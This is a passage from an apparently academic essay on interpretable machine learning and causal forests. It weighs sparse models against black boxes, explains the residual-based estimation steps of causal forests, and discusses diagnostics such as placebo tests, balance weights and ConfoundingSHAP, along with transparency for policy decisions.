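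Others object that a black box may perform better. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds that many real problems are too complicated for readable models, and cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. This is a good principle, but a test score doesn't measure patients' outcomes. The pneumonia networks had the best scores, yet using them might have led hospitals to send asthmatic patients home.

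### How to build a model that people can read

Because the usual tree algorithms never revise earlier splits, Rudin says, they may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. A sparse model comes from searching for the whole set of conditions that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

Size can mean the number of leaves in a tree or rules in a list. If λ is 0.01, another rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included.

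CORELS, an algorithm that solves this problem for rule lists, needed less than a minute to find the best list for a set of Florida criminal records. The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years in three cases:

- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

The three-rule model predicts no arrest for anyone who doesn't match a rule. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. But this doesn't show that three rules can match a complicated model because, as Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and people could probably understand it if its owner published it. With over 130 factors, if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake.

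Similar searches can produce trees, or scoring systems that add up whole-number points. In one of Rudin's examples, being 18 to 24 on release adds one point and a prior arrest under a local ordinance adds another. A total of two points means a 73.1% risk of another arrest within three years.

Generalised additive models, the kind Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, have a separate curve for each covariate. One popular version, the explainable boosting machine, builds these curves from very small trees. The algorithm takes one covariate, grows a tree to predict the model's remaining error, and adds a fraction of that tree to the covariate's curve. It does the same for each of the other covariates in turn, then repeats the whole cycle many times. The trees for age, for example, add up to a single curve that people can read from a chart.

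In the invented city, separate curves for age and language would do no better than the linear regression, so the model also needs a heat map for the two covariates together.

A short rule list, like the four-leaf tree, is simulatable and decomposable. An exact search also makes a list or tree more algorithmically transparent than the usual training does, because it proves that no other model scores better on the chosen formula. Different data might still produce a different model. Additive models are decomposable, and Billa and colleagues classify explainable boosting machines as decomposable too. Such a model with 46 curves is too large to simulate as a whole, but a person can still read off the 46 values and add them up. It is only partly algorithmically transparent, because the training builds the curves in many small steps without reconsidering earlier ones.

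### Why an accurate simple model might exist

For many problems, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best:

R(F, θ) = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ}

F is the class of models under consideration, L is the average loss on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the margin. If the best model misclassifies 10% of cases and θ is five percentage points, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 15%.

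Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably includes a readable model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) proved a version of this claim in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. They treat each model as a point in a space, where the distance between two points measures how much the models' predictions differ. If every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, then each ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains at least one simple model. The more separate balls the set has room for, the more models it must contain that are both simple and accurate.

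The proof works only if simple models are spread among the good complex ones. The loss must also change smoothly, so that two models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most Kδ, for some constant K.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that simple models lie close to complex ones. If the best complex model has a simple neighbour within δ, that neighbour's loss is at most Kδ higher, so it belongs to the Rashomon set whenever Kδ is no greater than θ. The size of the set then mainly indicates how many simple models there are. A sceptic should therefore ask whether short trees come that close to the best complex model.

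For some problems the guarantee is weak. Semenova and colleagues cite a result on approximating a smooth function of d covariates by N flat pieces, much like the leaves of a tree. The error is at most proportional to N^(−1/d), so halving this bound takes 2^d times as many pieces, which is four times as many for two covariates and over a thousand times as many for ten. Real outcomes often depend on only a few covariates, so short trees can do much better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

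Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify. They looked for indirect evidence in 38 classification data sets, using five algorithms that ranged from logistic regression to random forests. They estimated the size of each Rashomon set by sampling trees with seven levels. Where the sets were largest, all five algorithms performed similarly, within about 5%. ("Largest" is relative, since only about one tree in 10³⁹ belonged to such a set.)

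*Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends an easy check, which is to run several kinds of algorithm and look for a simple model if they perform about equally well. The check is most useful when the simple model would take a long time to find. If plain logistic regression is among the algorithms that do well, the analyst may already have the simple model she wants.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the effect to noise. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict either of them perfectly, and the finer details of a complex model add little accuracy. This would explain why simple models often do well on credit and criminal records. It gives less reason to expect simple models to do well at tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, where the right answer is seldom in doubt.

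### Training a simple model on a black box

An analyst who already has an accurate black box can use it to train a simple model, a method called distillation. She runs many cases through the black box and fits a short decision tree to its outputs instead of to the real outcomes. The tree can be more accurate than one trained directly on the records the black box learned from, because the black box's outputs are less noisy than the real outcomes and she can produce as many of them as she likes.

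Suppose the city has records on 1,000 residents, and a tree with 64 leaves puts about 16 of them in each. If the earnings of similar residents have a standard deviation of 400, the average in each leaf has a standard error of 400/√16, or 100. A forest can make more accurate estimates from the same records, because it averages over many ways of grouping people. Suppose its predictions are typically off by 60. The analyst can have it predict earnings for 100,000 realistic invented residents, over 1,500 for each leaf. The average prediction in a leaf will then typically be off by no more than about 60. With less noise, the algorithm is also less likely to choose a bad question by chance.

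Distillation doesn't help if the city has so many records that every leaf is already precise, or if the forest is no more accurate than the tree. A distilled tree also has the black box's mistakes. One distilled from the pneumonia networks would probably give asthmatics a low risk too, but a doctor reading it might notice the error.

Rudin's dilemma applies to a distilled tree only if the black box stays in use. A bank that replaces the black box with the tree can explain its lending decisions exactly. If it keeps lending according to the black box but shows applicants the tree, some will get a wrong explanation.

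A black box can also speed up the search for a sparse model. Billa and colleagues describe recent methods that use ensembles of trees to guide the search for the best small tree, which greatly reduces computing time.

### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Billa and colleagues tested their sixteen methods on 137 regression data sets, where the outcome is a number, and 79 classification data sets with two classes. In regression, explainable boosting machines ranked first. Symbolic regression, an additive neural network and a polynomial regression formed the next group, ahead of single trees, nearest neighbours and ordinary linear models. In classification, explainable boosting machines led slightly and naive Bayes did badly, but the other results overlapped too much for a clear ranking.

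The algorithm for optimal sparse trees produced much smaller trees than the usual algorithm, but their predictions were slightly worse and they took about a hundred times as long to train.

The benchmark included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy people give up for a readable model. It shows that the choice of readable model matters, especially in regression. A study that compares a random forest only with linear regression may exaggerate the loss of accuracy.

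*XNNTab* (2025) introduces a new type of neural network and compares both kinds of model on seven data sets. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine two measures of how well a model identifies each class. A perfect score is 1.

| Data set (abbreviated name) | Better of logistic regression and a decision tree | Best of a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
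| CR | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| CH | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.016 |
| AD | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| SB | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| CA | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| CO | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| GE | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

On five of the seven datasets, the simple model scores within 0.05 of the best black box. On GE, it scores almost a third lower. The paper's own network, which the paper classes as fully interpretable, scored 0.634 on GE, nearly matching the best black box. But people may find such a network harder to read than a short tree, and Billa and colleagues warn that comparisons published with a new method can unintentionally favour that method.

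Other studies also find that simple models lose little accuracy on tabular data, meaning records arranged in rows and columns. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for such data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap could matter a great deal to a hospital, though perhaps not to a shop that sends out coupons.

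In credit scoring, replacing a black box with a simple model seems to lose almost no accuracy. In 2018, FICO asked entrants in a competition to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead. Rudin, a member of that team, reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and the team won a prize.

Readable models can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results helped the researchers find problems in the data, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions.

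A simple model is likely to lose a lot of accuracy when an outcome depends on many covariates in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on such data, although they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets. In an extreme case, an outcome occurs if and only if an odd number of three yes-or-no covariates are "yes". If every combination is equally common, no single covariate or pair helps predict the outcome, so an additive model with curves and pairwise heat maps does no better than guessing. A tree needs eight leaves to predict the outcome correctly, and would need over a million with twenty such covariates.

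Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal fits this evidence better. The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies so much between data sets that a lender or hospital has to measure it on its own data, and a reporting rule would make it try to do so.

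### Images and language

Rudin makes her claim about accuracy mainly for data whose covariates have natural meanings, such as age or number of prior offences. Pixels don't have such meanings. If the camera moves slightly, the pixel that showed a bird's eye may show its beak, so a rule about that pixel is useless. Semenova and colleagues also caution that the trees they used to measure Rashomon sets may not suit image data.

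For images, Rudin therefore recommends a different kind of readable model, the prototype network, which learns typical parts of its training images, such as the head of a blue jay. It compares parts of a new image with these prototypes and classifies the image by a weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers derived them.

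A birdwatcher can check whether the network compared a throat with a sparrow's throat. But many layers of an ordinary neural network calculate the similarity, so she may not learn why the network rated the two throats as alike. In Lipton's terms, only the final step is decomposable.

In language, too, meaning depends on how words combine, since a word such as "hardly" can reverse what a sentence means. A model that writes text also has to choose each new word based on all the text before it. No rule list or additive model can do this nearly as well as a large language model, so Rudin's proposed ban would not apply to large language models.

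A bank doesn't need a language model to decide on a loan when the relevant facts fit in a table. It could use one to extract those facts from an applicant's letters and then apply a short scoring system to them. Someone would still have to check the extracted facts, but the applicant could read and dispute every one of them.

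## How does a causal model reach an estimate, and how can each step be checked?

A bank can score borrowers with a single model, but an analyst who uses a causal forest to estimate the effect of the invented city's training programme needs three. One predicts who takes the programme, another predicts earnings, and the forest estimates how the programme's effect varies. The first two are nuisance models, which she fits only to remove confounding. A mistake in either can distort the final estimate, and nobody could find it by examining the forest alone.

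### From records to residuals

The treatment model estimates e(x), the probability that a person with covariates x takes the programme. The outcome model estimates m(x), the earnings to expect from such a person when nobody knows whether she took part. In a step known as local centring, the analyst subtracts both predictions from what the records show:

treatment residual = W − e(x)

outcome residual = Y − m(x)

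W is 1 for participants and 0 for everyone else, and Y is earnings.

The city's caseworkers sent a quarter of the good speakers to training, so a participant who speaks well has a treatment residual of 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. If she is under 30, she earns 2,000 with the programme and would earn 1,700 without it. The outcome model predicts 1,775, because a quarter of her group took part, so her outcome residual is 2,000 − 1,775, or 225. Dividing 225 by 0.75 gives 300, the true effect for her group. A non-participant from the same group has a treatment residual of −0.25 and an outcome residual of −75, and dividing the second by the first also gives 300.

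Real earnings are too noisy for one person's ratio to mean much, so the forest has to pool many people. Each person's residuals must come from models trained without that person's data. A flexible model trained on a woman's own earnings could nearly reproduce them, so her residual would be close to zero whatever the programme did for her. The most widely used software, an R package called grf, fits random forests as nuisance models and predicts each person's values using only trees trained without that person's data. In simulations, *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning* (2024) found that this left some bias and that splitting the data into parts, as in cross-validation, worked better.

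### From residuals to an effect

Like other decision trees, the trees in a causal forest split the data using yes-or-no questions, but the algorithm chooses the questions that make the estimated effects in the resulting groups as different as possible. In the city example, it would choose a question about language rather than age.

An algorithm that searches for differences will find some by chance, so each tree uses half of its cases to choose the questions and the other half to fill the leaves. This precaution is called honesty. Athey and colleagues used it in the student-aid trials because it keeps a student's own outcome from influencing the weight that student receives.

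An ordinary forest would now average the predictions of its trees. In *Generalized Random Forests* (2016), Athey, Tibshirani and Wager use the trees to measure similarity instead. To estimate the effect for someone with covariates x, the forest gives person i the weight

αᵢ(x) = (1/B) Σ_b 1{i shares a leaf with x in tree b} / n_b(x)

where B is the number of trees and n_b(x) is the number of cases in that leaf. Suppose there are only two trees. In the first, four people share the leaf, and in the second, only two of those four do. The two who appear in both leaves get a weight of (1/4 + 1/2)/2, or 3/8 each, and the other two get 1/8 each.

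The estimated CATE is the weighted covariance of the two residuals divided by the weighted variance of the treatment residuals. Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026), in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, write it as

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − W̄)(Yᵢ − Ȳ) / Σ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − W̄)²

Here W and Y are the residuals, and the bars mark their weighted means. The next table gives an invented example with four people of equal weight.

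| Person | Treatment residual | Outcome residual | Outcome residual minus its mean of 50 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 200 | 150 | 75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −100 | −150 | 75 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 | −50 | 25 |

The treatment residuals have a mean of zero, so each product is the treatment residual times the fourth column. The average product is 50 and the average squared treatment residual is 0.25, so the estimated effect is 50/0.25, or 200.

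A causal forest pools across its trees before dividing, so its estimate is generally not an average of the effects that separate trees would give, as *Variable importance for causal forests* (2023) points out. Reading one tree therefore reveals even less than it does in Breiman's forests.

### Scoring an effect that nobody has observed

Since no record contains an effect to train on, the R-loss offers a substitute that uses only residuals:

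R-loss = average of [(Y − m(x)) − (W − e(x)) τ(x)]²

A good estimate τ(x) predicts how far people's earnings depart from expectation, given how far their treatment did. For the four people above, an effect of 200 gives the lowest R-loss, 5,000, while 100 and 300 both give 7,500. Most of that 5,000 is noise in earnings, so the R-loss can rank two effect models, but its size reveals little about how wrong either is. It also assumes that the nuisance models are accurate.

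*Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2017) built a general method on this loss, the R-learner, and showed that it tolerates mild errors in the nuisance models. The R-learner is a meta-learner, a method that can use any prediction algorithm to estimate effects. In the version that *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) describes, the analyst divides each person's outcome residual by their treatment residual, then fits a regression to these ratios, weighted by the squared treatment residuals. The ratios for the four people are 400, 200, 200 and 0, with equal weights, so the average is again 200.

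The simplest meta-learner fits one model of earnings to participants and another to non-participants, then estimates the effect as the difference between their predictions. It has no treatment model to check, but if the two outcome models err in different ways, the difference in their errors looks like an effect. The main transparency advantage of meta-learners is that the last regression can be a short formula, whereas a causal forest always ends in an ensemble.

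For average effects, analysts often use doubly robust scores, which combine predicted outcomes with a correction for the errors in those predictions. Knaus (2024), in *Treatment Effect Estimators as Weighted Outcomes*, gives the standard form:

Γ = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + W(Y − μ₁(x))/e(x) − (1 − W)(Y − μ₀(x))/(1 − e(x))

The outcome models μ₁ and μ₀ predict earnings with and without the programme. Suppose μ₁ predicts 1,900 for good speakers under 30 instead of the correct 2,000, so the predicted effect is 200. Participants, a quarter of the group, score 200 + 100/0.25, or 600, and non-participants score 200. The average is 300, which is correct. If μ₁ and μ₀ are right but e(x) is wrong, the errors in the numerators are zero on average, so the average score is still correct. If both models are wrong, with μ₁ at 1,900 and e(x) at 0.5, the average is 250 instead of 300.

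The formula printed in Rehill and Biddle's preprint is different, and presumably a misprint. With perfect nuisance models it would average 600 for this group, which is twice the effect. They also describe the forest's last step as a weighted average of these scores, but grf calculates the CATE as the ratio of covariance to variance. Neither point should affect their results, which come from the software.

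### How much of the chain can a person follow?

The calculation as a whole is not simulatable in Lipton's sense. The final division is simple arithmetic, but the weights and residuals it uses come from thousands of trees.

The chain is partly decomposable, meaning that some of its steps can be understood on their own. "She earned 225 more than expected" is a plain statement, and so is "he shares a leaf with her in a third of the trees". But the expected earnings in the first statement come from a forest that nobody can read.

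The causal forest does best on algorithmic transparency. Every step has a stated purpose, and mathematicians have proved that the estimates approach the true CATE as the sample grows, provided the assumptions hold. Knaus calls such methods a "grey box". Their steps and theoretical properties are well understood, but an analyst normally doesn't get coefficients or weights showing how the steps worked together on her own data. The proofs apply to very large samples, so she can't use them to judge whether the default settings suit a survey of a few thousand people.

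### A model with open assumptions and a closed function

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, wants analysts to state their causal assumptions in a graph, with arrows running from causes to effects, so that others can judge whether the assumptions are plausible. He calls this "transparency", a sense of the word that Lipton's scheme leaves out.

A graph for the city would have arrows from language to the programme, from language to earnings, from age to earnings, and from the programme to earnings. Its assumptions lie in the arrows it leaves out. It has no arrow from age to the programme, which implies that among people with equal language skill, all age groups take part equally often. Anyone can check this in the records. The graph also omits motivation. A caseworker who knows that her colleagues favour motivated people can object to this without knowing any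 statistics, but no one could confirm her objection from the records.

The arrows don't specify the shape of the relationships. The same graph is compatible with a four-leaf tree and with a forest of 50,000 trees, so the assumptions can be fully open while the fitted function is opaque. The flu regression had the opposite problem, since anyone could read its coefficient on vaccination but had to guess what its builder had assumed about age.

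A graph also shows which covariates an analyst should leave out. Rehill and Biddle faced this question in their main example, where they estimated how an additional year of education affects people's incomes in Australia, using the 2021–22 wave of a large household survey. Most of the survey's almost 7,000 variables describe people's lives long after they left school. Controlling for something that education itself changed, such as a person's current job, could remove part of the effect, so they kept 34 covariates that education could not have changed, mainly about family background, for 15,360 people.

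The treatment is years of education, so the treatment model predicts how many years a person had, and the residual is the actual number minus the prediction. With 50,000 trees, the forest estimated an average gain of 5,753 dollars per extra year, with a standard error of 316 dollars.

Some later events could still help to explain why the gain varies. Having children, for instance, may reduce what women earn from their education. Rehill and Biddle note that this variable would be a bad control in the nuisance models but useful in the final forest. They left it out because one of their software packages, EconML, could not use different covariates in different models. A graph would show why the variable belongs in the final forest but not in the nuisance models, which readers could not learn from even the most readable forest.

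### Why nuisance models need diagnosis more than explanation

Nobody evaluating the city's programme needs to know why the treatment model gives a certain resident a 75% chance of taking part. Rehill and Biddle argue that if the nuisance models remove confounding, nobody needs to understand them, and if they don't, the analyst has to improve them or use another method. This seems mostly right, though an expert who sees what a nuisance model relies on may notice that it leaves out something important.

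The test of a treatment model is whether its residuals still contain confounding, not how accurately it predicts treatment. In a randomised trial, even the best possible treatment model predicts no better than chance, because a coin toss decided who got the treatment. If a treatment model predicts perfectly, all its residuals are zero and there is nothing left from which to estimate an effect.

The next table uses the caseworkers' scheme to show how much depends on this. It gives the average effect when one or both nuisance models leave out language. The effect is calculated for all residents at once, as covariance divided by variance.

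| Treatment model | Outcome model | Estimated average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uses language | Uses language | 200 |
| Uses language | Ignores language | 200 |
| Ignores language | Uses language | 150 |
| Ignores language | Ignores language | −150 |

A correct treatment model makes up for a poor outcome model, but the reverse is only partly true. The forest might reduce some of the error from a poor treatment model by separating good speakers from weak ones, since language also changes the effect. It would not reliably do this for a confounder that leaves the effect unchanged, because its trees split the data according to differences in effect.

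A plot of the treatment model's probabilities can also show poor overlap. If a group has a 1% chance of treatment, the doubly robust score divides by 0.01, and an error of 100 in the predicted outcome of a participant becomes 10,000. Poor overlap is harder to notice in the forest's ratio, because people whose treatment was almost certain have residuals near zero and contribute little. An estimate that seems to describe them may depend mainly on others in the same leaves.

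Such a plot can also expose unexpected selection. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019) analysed data simulated from a randomised study of American school students. Assignment should have been unpredictable, but some students seemed more likely than others to receive the treatment, so the paper treated the study as observational. The plot's reliability depends on the model used to produce it, and it covers only recorded covariates. If caseworkers never select unmotivated people and motivation isn't recorded, a plot based on age and language can still show no problem.

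### What a placebo test can catch

A placebo test replaces real data with data that should show no effect. Rehill and Biddle first shuffled years of education among the people in their survey, then separately shuffled incomes. The estimated effect should fall to zero both times.

| Data | Estimated effect per year (dollars) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 5,753 | 316 |
| Education shuffled | 9 | 256 |
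| Income shuffled | −716 | 535 |

Rehill and Biddle take the first result as a sign that the outcome model works well and the second as a sign that the treatment model works less well. This makes sense if the analyst keeps the nuisance models' original predictions after shuffling the data. In the city, suppose the analyst shuffles participation but keeps an outcome model that leaves out language. The treatment residuals still depend on language because the original treatment predictions do, and the outcome residuals depend on it because the outcome model leaves it out. The test then gives an estimated effect of 240 even though the shuffled participation is random, which shows that the outcome model is bad.

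The test is much weaker if she refits both models to the shuffled data. Shuffling makes participants and non-participants alike, so even the raw comparison between them, which gave −150 in the city, would pass.

The result of −716 is weak evidence of a fault because it lies 1.3 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. Rehill and Biddle say that they could not reject an effect of zero. After plotting the estimates across levels of education and income, they conclude that the effect seems well identified.

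That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Suppose ambitious people stay in school longer and would have earned more anyway. Shuffling education breaks its link with every other variable, including ambition, so the placebo estimate is zero however badly ambition distorts the real one. The test can detect a procedure that produces spurious effects, but not an unrecorded confounder. Rehill and Biddle add that nobody has established how well such tests work for effects that vary between people.

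### Tracing an estimate back to people

Knaus opens the grey box from another side. He shows that many causal estimates, including those of a causal forest, equal a weighted sum of the recorded outcomes:

τ̂ = Σ ωᵢYᵢ

For the four people in the worked example, the weights on their outcome residuals are ½, ½, −½ and −½. To get weights on actual earnings, Knaus also has to trace the outcome model's predictions back to the people in its training data. He can do this for random forests, which predict by averaging recorded outcomes, but not for many neural networks or for the lasso, a popular form of regression that drops weak covariates. An analyst who wants these weights has to choose an outcome model that allows this tracing.

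The weights show whom the estimate compares. If an analyst applies them to age instead of earnings and the result is far from zero, the treated people in the comparison are older or younger than the untreated ones. Knaus did this for 9,915 people in a study of how 401(k) plans, an American form of retirement saving, affect net assets. With the software's default settings, the weighted treated and untreated groups often differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations on a covariate, and sometimes by more than 0.2. The estimated effects ranged from −21,000 to 78,000 dollars. After he had the software tune its settings, the differences were at most 0.1, and the effects ranged from 8,000 to 23,000 dollars.

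Someone who saw only the default results might have written a report about the people the plans impoverish. This check is probably the most useful, because it examines each person's estimate separately and gives the analyst something to correct.

He also replaced the real outcomes with invented ones in which treatment raised everyone's outcome by exactly one. Causal forests and a related method gave estimates between 0.93 and 1.01. The error is small, but it shows that some variation in estimated effects can come from the calculation itself. Balance on recorded covariates doesn't guarantee balance on unrecorded ones.

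When balance doesn't settle which of several models to use, the analyst can compare them with the method in Guo and Gao's *Trustworthy Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2026). It uses doubly robust scores to estimate the difference between two models' errors, and returns a set of models that, in large samples, contains the best one with a probability the analyst chooses. Even the best model may be poor, and the comparison assumes no unmeasured confounding.

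### Which covariates cause the confounding?

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) explains why running SHAP on the nuisance models fails to identify confounders. A covariate can strongly influence who gets the treatment without affecting the outcome, or the reverse, and it is not a confounder in either case. A covariate can also matter for confounding even if neither model uses it. Suppose caseworkers select people for treatment by one language test, employers set pay by another, and both tests are noisy measures of true fluency. The treatment model may use only the first test and the outcome model only the second, yet adjusting for fluency alone would remove the confounding.

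Their method applies the Shapley formula to the confounding itself. For any set of covariates S, it calculates

b_S = (difference between treated and untreated people who share S) − (average effect among people who share S)

This is the bias left over after adjusting for S alone. It then credits each covariate with its average contribution to removing the bias.

In the city, the raw difference is −150 and the true average effect is 200, so the bias without any adjustment is −350. Adjusting for age leaves the average bias at −350, and adjusting for language removes it. Language therefore accounts for all of the bias and age for none of it, even though age strongly predicts earnings.

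Brockschmidt and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 17 covariates, and it ranked the five true confounders highest. In data from a randomised HIV trial, where there should be no confounding, all values were close to zero. In a study of heart catheters in intensive care, a score for the severity of illness ranked among the main confounders, which makes medical sense because severity affects both who gets a catheter and who dies. The patient's ID number, which they added as a check, had a value close to zero.

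A value of zero is harder to interpret, because a covariate may increase the bias in some combinations and reduce it in others. The method also has to estimate the bias for many sets of covariates. The 34 covariates in the schooling study form about 17 billion sets, so the method would have to use a sample of them.

ConfoundingSHAP's main limitation is that it can divide up only the confounding that the recorded covariates can remove, because it defines the bias as zero once all of them are in the set. If the caseworkers choose people by motivation, which isn't recorded, the method will still divide a bias between language and age, but that bias will have been measured against a wrong estimate.

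### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis assumes a hidden confounder of a certain strength and works out how far it could move the estimate.

A rough version for the schooling study might assume that, among people with the same 34 covariates, each additional year of education comes with an extra 0.2 standard deviations of some unrecorded ability. That ability would account for the whole estimated gain of 5,753 dollars if one standard deviation of it raised income by about 28,800 dollars. If it raised income by only 9,600 dollars, the estimated gain would still fall by a third, to about 3,800 dollars. That drop is about six times the standard error of 316 dollars, which measures only sampling error and would be just as small if the study had missed an important confounder.

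The calculation can show that a conclusion is fragile, but the 0.2 and the 9,600 have to come from outside the data. Rehill and Biddle think their survey probably lacks key confounders. They consider their estimate much less convincing than one based on an instrument. An instrument here is a source of differences in schooling that is unrelated to people's abilities and affects their incomes only through their education. Earlier Australian research had used one.

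## Do the reasons for transparency hold for causal models?

Suppose an Australian minister reads a causal forest's estimate that each additional year of education raises incomes by 5,753 dollars, and considers raising the school-leaving age. The government would make that decision, not the forest, and the reform would apply to every pupil, whatever effect the forest estimates for her. Unlike the nurse, a pupil who has to stay on for another year can't ask which detail in her file made the difference, but she can ask why the government thinks pupils will benefit. The government's answer would rest partly on a model that nobody can read.

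Rehill and Biddle argue that the usual reasons for transparency still apply to causal models. A causal forest is as opaque as a predictive one, and officials in a democracy have to answer for decisions that rely on it. But causal models differ from predictive ones in ways that change what people need to know. Nobody has the correct answers to check the estimates against, several models work in sequence, and a person usually interprets the result before anyone acts.

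Transparency is harder to do without in causal models because there are no correct answers to test them against. Krishnan argued that testing can often replace interpretation, and a bank that distrusts its default model can wait and count the defaults, but a ministry can't observe what pupils would have earned without the additional year. Its confidence has to come from assumptions, mathematical proofs and checks on each step, which someone has to understand. Rehill and Biddle say little about this, but it seems the best reason to require more transparency in causal models than in predictive ones.

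The sequence of models makes explanations harder to interpret. An explanation of the final forest alone leaves out the nuisance models. If an explanation of the whole chain shows that changing a resident's language skill changes the programme's estimated effect on her, the analyst can't tell whether the programme works differently for good speakers or whether the correction for confounding has changed.

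### Usability and accountability

Rehill and Biddle divide transparency by audience because a person interprets the result. They call it usability when it helps analysts and decision-makers learn from a model and find its faults, and accountability when it is for the people subject to the policy.

Most criticism of predictive models concerns the second group. A bank can profit from an accurate default model even if its staff learn nothing from it, so understanding the model is incidental to its purpose. But if a causal forest estimates an effect for each of 10,000 residents of the invented city, an official can't tell from those estimates what to change. She needs a pattern, such as good speakers gaining three times as much as weak ones, and then a possible reason for it, such as the teachers speaking too fast. Finding such patterns is much of the point of estimating effects that vary.

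She also needs to know how far to trust them. Rehill and Biddle want decision-makers to understand enough to notice what the analyst missed.

This contrast depends more on what people do with a model than on how it works. A scientist who fits a predictive model of pneumonia deaths to get ideas has to be able to read it. A college that wants to remind half its students about financial aid needs only a ranking by estimated effect. A companion paper, *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods* (Rehill and Biddle, 2023), makes the same point by distinguishing models with direct power, whose output settles what happens to someone, from models with indirect power, which inform a person who decides. The same causal forest can have either kind of power.

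When the forest's power is indirect, explaining the forest gives people only part of what they need to hold anyone accountable. They also need to know which patterns the officials took to be causal, which ones the officials ignored, and what other evidence they used. Rehill and Biddle therefore treat the outcome as a joint decision by a person and a model.

### Does a human decision-maker make the model matter less?

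Rehill and Biddle think transparency of the model itself matters less for oversight when a human official is in charge, because the official has other evidence, or at least common sense, to draw on. In the policy process they describe, five steps come between an evaluation and a decision: identifying issues, analysing them, choosing policy instruments, consulting and coordinating. Someone could catch a bad estimate at any of these steps.

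But these steps offer protection only if people can tell when to disagree with the model. Green and Chen's participants had the final say on every defendant and still couldn't judge how accurate the risk model was. Rehill and Biddle acknowledge this problem, which researchers call automation bias. They cite Jennifer Logg, who attributes it to a poor "theory of machine", meaning that people have a sense of how other people reach conclusions but not of how algorithms do. Rehill and Biddle suspect that causal machine learning could cause more of this bias than familiar regressions do, because it is newer and more complex, and they call for experiments on how it affects decisions.

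Their two positions are hard to combine. An official who can't question an estimate adds little oversight, so her presence is a poor reason to demand less of the model. Whether she can question it depends on what else she knows. If the forest had estimated an average gain of 50,000 dollars from a year of education, a minister could have compared that with earlier research and become suspicious. If it estimates an unusually large gain for women over 50 whose fathers were labourers, she may have no other figure to compare. Her judgement is therefore likely to be least reliable on the differences between small groups, which are the main reason to use a causal forest.

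A correct estimate can also mislead her. Rehill and Biddle worry that a method designed to find differences in effects will encourage officials to restrict programmes to the people who gain most. They cite studies of energy use that applied causal forests to "nudges". If the nudges were restricted in this way, people with low estimated effects would miss out on something that might help them a little. Offering a programme to everyone can reduce stigma and administrative costs, but the forest's estimates include neither benefit. Rehill and Biddle add that the forest's error estimates leave out errors in the nuisance models, so small differences may look more certain than they are. They admit that nobody has yet shown that such estimates push officials towards restricting programmes.

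Rehill and Biddle accept that the argument from human judgement no longer applies when a rule assigns treatment directly from estimated effects. Such rules are easy to produce. According to the *grf guide*, the standard causal forest package can also learn a small tree for assigning treatment, and can evaluate how well a treatment rule works. In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues discuss an employment office that wants to learn which job seekers to send on its programmes. Such an office could send everyone whose estimated effect is positive, or fill a limited number of places with the people whose estimated effects are highest. Firms can similarly offer discounts to the customers whose behaviour a discount is most likely to change, and hospitals could use estimated effects to choose treatments.

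A job seeker turned down by such a rule is in a worse position than the nurse. The bank's model predicts that the nurse may not repay, and she could prove it wrong by repaying a loan from another lender. The employment office's model predicts that the job seeker would gain little from a course. Even if she later takes the course and finds a good job, nobody will know whether she would have found it anyway. Because her own outcome can't disprove the estimate, she depends even more on an explanation of where it came from. The case for transparency is therefore at least as strong for systems with direct power as it is for credit scores.

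### Can a more usable model be harder to oversee?

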